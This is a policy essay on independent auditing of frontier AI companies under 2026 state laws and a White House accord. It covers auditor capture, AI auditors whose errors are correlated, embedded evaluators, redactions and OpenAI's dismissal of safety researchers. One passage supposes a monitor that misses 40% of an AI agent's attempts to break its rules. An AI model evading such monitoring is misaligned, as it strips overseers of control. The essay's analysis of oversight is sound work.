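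An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after a chance to correct the problem, and the agency can refer it to the Attorney General. The law sets no fines, even for auditing without registration. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their profession's own standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, so the agency or a court could have audits rechecked later.

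Registration requires no examination. An auditor describes its services, procedures and any certifications, pays a fee and receives a number, which it must display in its advertising. The agency must state that registration is not an endorsement, but a customer who sees an official number in an advertisement may assume it is.

The second law, SB 813, requires the same agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how to approve "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider their technical staff, methods and independence from the companies they assess. It must also create procedures for withdrawing approval that take into account false statements in audit reports. A company may pay for its own assessment at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

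An earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have created a commission to write both minimum legal standards and more demanding safety standards, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The enacted law instead gives the work to an existing agency, which must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may be willing to point out each other's bad practices, but they also share an interest in standards that none of them would find expensive.

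SB 813 gives companies a legal reason to volunteer for an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the court can treat an audit done to one of the recognised standards as relevant, though not conclusive. A favourable report could be worth a lot to a company that expects lawsuits. In the credit-ratings model, rating agencies inflate their ratings when they can charge enough for a good one. Auditors could face the same incentive, so it becomes more important for the state to check how they reach their conclusions. The state agency can withdraw approval from a dishonest auditor, but it has no duty to repeat any of the auditor's tests.

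Virginia may go further by licensing auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that HB 797 instructs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the idea and recommend legislation, which could reach lawmakers in early 2027. The coalition, an advocacy group that worked on the Illinois and California laws, compares AI auditors to the large accounting firms, whose reputations depend on honest work. It cites Arthur Andersen's collapse as proof that fraud can destroy an auditor, but Andersen had approved Enron's accounts for years before it collapsed, and the surviving firms then needed a public inspector, the PCAOB. A dishonest auditor could lose a licence sooner than it would lose its reputation, if the state discovered its false reports.

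### The White House accord

The six signatories of the accord will choose auditors before any of these state rules apply. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The two-page document describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended
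- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

The arrangement resembles financial auditing, where a committee of directors hires the auditor. It would give an auditor someone to complain to if managers ignored a finding. But the accord created no new legal requirements. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. The accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

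*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the steps and deadlines the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The agreement sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

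Each company is therefore due to hire its auditor at least a month before it must have the standards the auditor will use. This could work well if the auditor tells the company which draft standards are too vague to test. But the auditor could also end up helping to write the standards and then judging them, which is close to the self-review that California will prohibit. The short deadline also favours firms that already work for the company, since a new firm would need time to check for conflicts of interest and learn how the company's systems work.

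Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could honour the same pledge with audits of very different quality. Desai recommends minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent reviews of the auditors' work. Schellman sells accredited audits of this kind and would gain customers from such rules, but the accord does leave these matters open, and Illinois has only partly settled them.

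The accord could eventually affect how developers comply with Illinois's Act. The Act allows state officials to let developers comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, provided it requires substantially equivalent independent audits. The accord would not qualify because it is voluntary and sets no detailed audit requirements. If Congress or a federal agency turned it into binding rules, whether they qualified would depend on the details the signatories left out, and weak audit requirements might not count as equivalent.

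### Grades of assurance and conditions of independence

Most of these rules treat an audit as something a company either has or lacks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), a proposal by Miles Brundage and many other researchers, instead grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

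Grading audits by level of assurance would make it harder to pass off a superficial audit as a thorough one. In the hiring example, an auditor who queried the tool for two weeks through the vendor's test account could honestly claim only a low level. To claim the highest, the auditor would need evidence the vendor could not have doctored, since the proofs about black-box audits show that an operator who controls every answer can always pass. But a dishonest auditor could also exaggerate the level of assurance, so somebody still has to inspect the audit.

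The proposal therefore includes rules on conflicts of interest. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and use standard contract terms, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. People moving between companies and auditors would have to observe a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues also suggest seeking ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they assess. None of the 2026 rules does this. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's four-step scale of independence, the Illinois Act and the White House accord both reach only the third step, an outside auditor whom the company pays.

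The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out five conditions for evaluators working inside AI companies. Most of them would suit any audit. The letter says evaluators should have editorial control and no other significant business with AI companies. Each company should admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise and let them publish where they disagree. The letter also says evaluators should be open about their methods and access, be protected from retaliation, and see what senior employees doing similar work can see.

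On several points, the letter is stricter than the Illinois Act:

| Point | Evaluator Forum | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Other business with the company | None that is significant | No "financial interest", which the Act leaves undefined |
| Number of evaluators | Several organisations | One is enough |
| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Blank |
| Funding after a critical report | Should be secure | Blank |
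| Redactions | Time-limited, for listed reasons | For listed reasons, with no time limit |

The condition on funding would do the most to prevent capture, but the letter does not explain where the money would come from. Many of the signatories run or work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they have a professional interest in better access and secure funding. Their arguments therefore need careful examination, but they are consistent with what researchers found in Gujarat's factories. The Forum has also written some of its conditions into a standard, AEF-1, and reports that a few evaluation groups have begun to adopt it.

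### Public auditors and publicly paid auditors

A government could do the audits itself, so that the auditor would not depend on paying clients. The UK AI Security Institute already tests advanced models, and it does not have to report favourable results to keep a customer. Bova and colleagues' model also suggests that a public auditor would avoid the periodic lapses of private ones.

Clark and Hadfield object that private investment will outpace public budgets. An honest public auditor may still do a superficial audit if it cannot hire enough specialists. It also depends on politicians, who can cut its budget or replace its leaders, as they recently did at the PCAOB. A government that wants its country's companies to win a commercial or military competition may not welcome bad news about them.

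A regulator could instead assign private auditors and pay them from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Illinois already has a way to raise the money, because the Act requires each large developer to pay its share of the state's administrative costs. If lawmakers added the cost of audits to that charge, developers would still pay for the audits, but an auditor's income would no longer depend on pleasing them.

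Random assignment would be harder for AI audits than it was in Gujarat. If only three firms can audit a frontier model competently, and two of them have recently worked for the developer, only one is left to assign. Backchecks would also have to be more frequent. In Gujarat, an auditor with several clients could expect at least one backcheck. At the same 20% rate, an AI auditor with a single client and one audit a year would have a 51% chance of avoiding backchecks for three years (0.8³). Since there are few large developers, a regulator could probably backcheck part of every audit.

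### AI auditors with the same blind spots

Having AI models do much of the work can make audits cheaper. But an AI auditor built on the same model as the system it checks may miss the same faults, even if a separate company operates it. Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol for grading independence therefore considers which model an auditor runs on as well as which organisation employs it.

Suppose an employer's screening tool marks down applicants with career gaps because its underlying model learned to treat such gaps as a sign of poor commitment. This would disadvantage many women who took time off to raise children. An auditor built on the same model accepts the tool's explanation because it learned the same association, without any intent to deceive on either side.

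A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a company's internal AI reviewer and an outside AI auditor each miss a share m of all faults. The share that both of them miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

where r is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. If each misses 20%, then together they miss 4% when their mistakes are unrelated, 12% when r is 0.5, and the full 20% when they make exactly the same mistakes. In that last case, the outside auditor has added nothing. Hiring ten more auditors built on the same model would not help either, although a report with twelve favourable opinions would look impressive.

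Using a model from another developer should lower the correlation but may not remove it, because developers train their models on much of the same text. A regulator could measure the correlation by planting known faults in a practice system and recording which ones each auditor misses. If two auditors miss the same faults far more often than chance would predict, their agreement should count for little. The 2026 laws do not require auditors to disclose which AI models they use. Such a rule would fit naturally in California's requirement to list an auditor's standards and explain its claims of accuracy.

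### Evaluators inside the company

Human evaluators who work inside AI companies raise a similar problem, since they may come to think like the staff. The Evaluator Forum's letter cites public calls for these embedded evaluators from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who posted first, and from the heads of xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 had already shown that a company could give an outsider much of an employee's access.

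Embedding evaluators inside AI companies would help with several of the hardest problems in auditing. An embedded evaluator can read test results the company chose not to publish and ask engineers why they changed a safeguard. The company would also find it harder to prepare a special version of a system for someone who sits next to the people building it. The AI Evaluator Forum wants this access to cover training, deployment and incidents that have caused harm, as well as finished models.

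Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may come to see risks as the staff do. Someone who eats lunch with the safety team every day learns how hard its members work and which problems they consider unavoidable. After six months, a risk that would have alarmed a newcomer may seem normal. The evaluator may also hope to be invited back or to get a job. In Short and colleagues' supply-chain study, returning auditors reported fewer violations, which is consistent with this kind of influence but does not prove it.

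Supporters of embedding can reply that outside auditors miss more faults than embedded evaluators would suppress. In an invented example, an outside auditor would find and report 30 of 100 faults, while an embedded evaluator would find 70. The embedded evaluator is more useful as long as it reports at least 43% of what it finds (30/70). The faults it leaves out might be the most serious, but the example shows that much better access can justify some loss of independence, particularly if other auditors remain outside.

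To limit absorption, an evaluation group could also rotate the people it sends and have colleagues who never visited the company decide the final conclusions. Several groups could work there independently, as the Forum recommends, so that one group's silence about a problem would stand out. With rotation, however, each new evaluator spends weeks learning how the company works. Three weeks is probably too short for much friendship to develop, but it is also a short time to understand a complicated system.

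### What the company may cut from a report

A report can harm a company more when the evaluator has seen more. If it describes how to get past a safeguard before the company has fixed the weakness, it could help criminals. It could also reveal legitimate trade secrets or private customer conversations. Companies that could not remove such details would probably give evaluators less access.

The company could also give the same reasons for removing embarrassing findings. Suppose an evaluator finds that a monitoring system misses 40% of an AI agent's attempts to break its rules. The company could argue that publishing the figure would encourage attackers. Publication would also hurt sales, and a reader who saw only the redaction could not tell which concern had led the company to remove the figure.

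The Forum would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and only through a time-limited process. Illinois allows redactions for similar reasons and requires the developer to describe and justify what it removed, as far as those concerns allow. Both let the company decide first what to redact, and neither appoints anyone to settle disagreements.

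Evaluators and companies could resolve many of these disputes by publishing the conclusion before the details. The evaluator could report immediately that the monitoring system had a serious weakness, then explain how to exploit it after the company had fixed it. A regulator with the unredacted report could check that the redactions removed only what was necessary. Illinois officials would need a clearer right to see the unredacted report before they could do this.

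### Evaluators who share one outlook

Critics also complain that some evaluation groups are too close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose donors have funded a lot of research on catastrophic risks from AI. Some of the movement's members work at evaluation groups and others at AI companies, and many of them know each other.

The criticism allows for mistakes in either direction. Evaluators who expect AI to cause a catastrophe might interpret ambiguous results as signs of one, or give too little attention to problems such as discrimination. They might also be lenient towards a company whose staff share their aims. If two evaluation groups have the same donors and assumptions, their agreement may not provide much independent confirmation, as with two auditors built on the same model.

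Evaluators who share an outlook can still be right, and readers can often test a report by examining its evidence. The Forum's call for several evaluators with "differing viewpoints and areas of expertise" is a reasonable response. The letter's conditions have broad support. Its signatories include Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, as well as people who work mainly on catastrophic risks. But the companies will decide which evaluators to let in. Publishing evaluators' donors and former employers with their reports would let readers judge how independent two similar opinions are.

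### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even independent evaluators depend on what employees feel able to tell them. On 9 October 2026, ten days after its president signed the White House accord, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

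The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

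Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something important, and whether the dismissal was fair would then depend on the rule and the information. Even without knowing who was right, other employees who think they could be fired for talking to an evaluator may answer only the questions they are asked. An honest evaluator could then write a favourable report without learning what they left out.

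The new rules offer little protection to employees who talk to their company's auditor. The Illinois Act prohibits a developer from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. It does not cover reports to the auditor, although the state's general whistleblower law may cover some. California protects the employees of auditors but not, in these two laws, the employees of the companies they audit. The Evaluator Forum wants "candid and direct one-on-one communication" with staff, but its condition on retaliation protects only the evaluators.

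A company and its evaluator could reduce the risk by agreeing in writing, before the work begins, on what employees may discuss and whom to ask when they are unsure. Illinois lawmakers could pass a short amendment adding the auditor to the list of people to whom staff may safely report.
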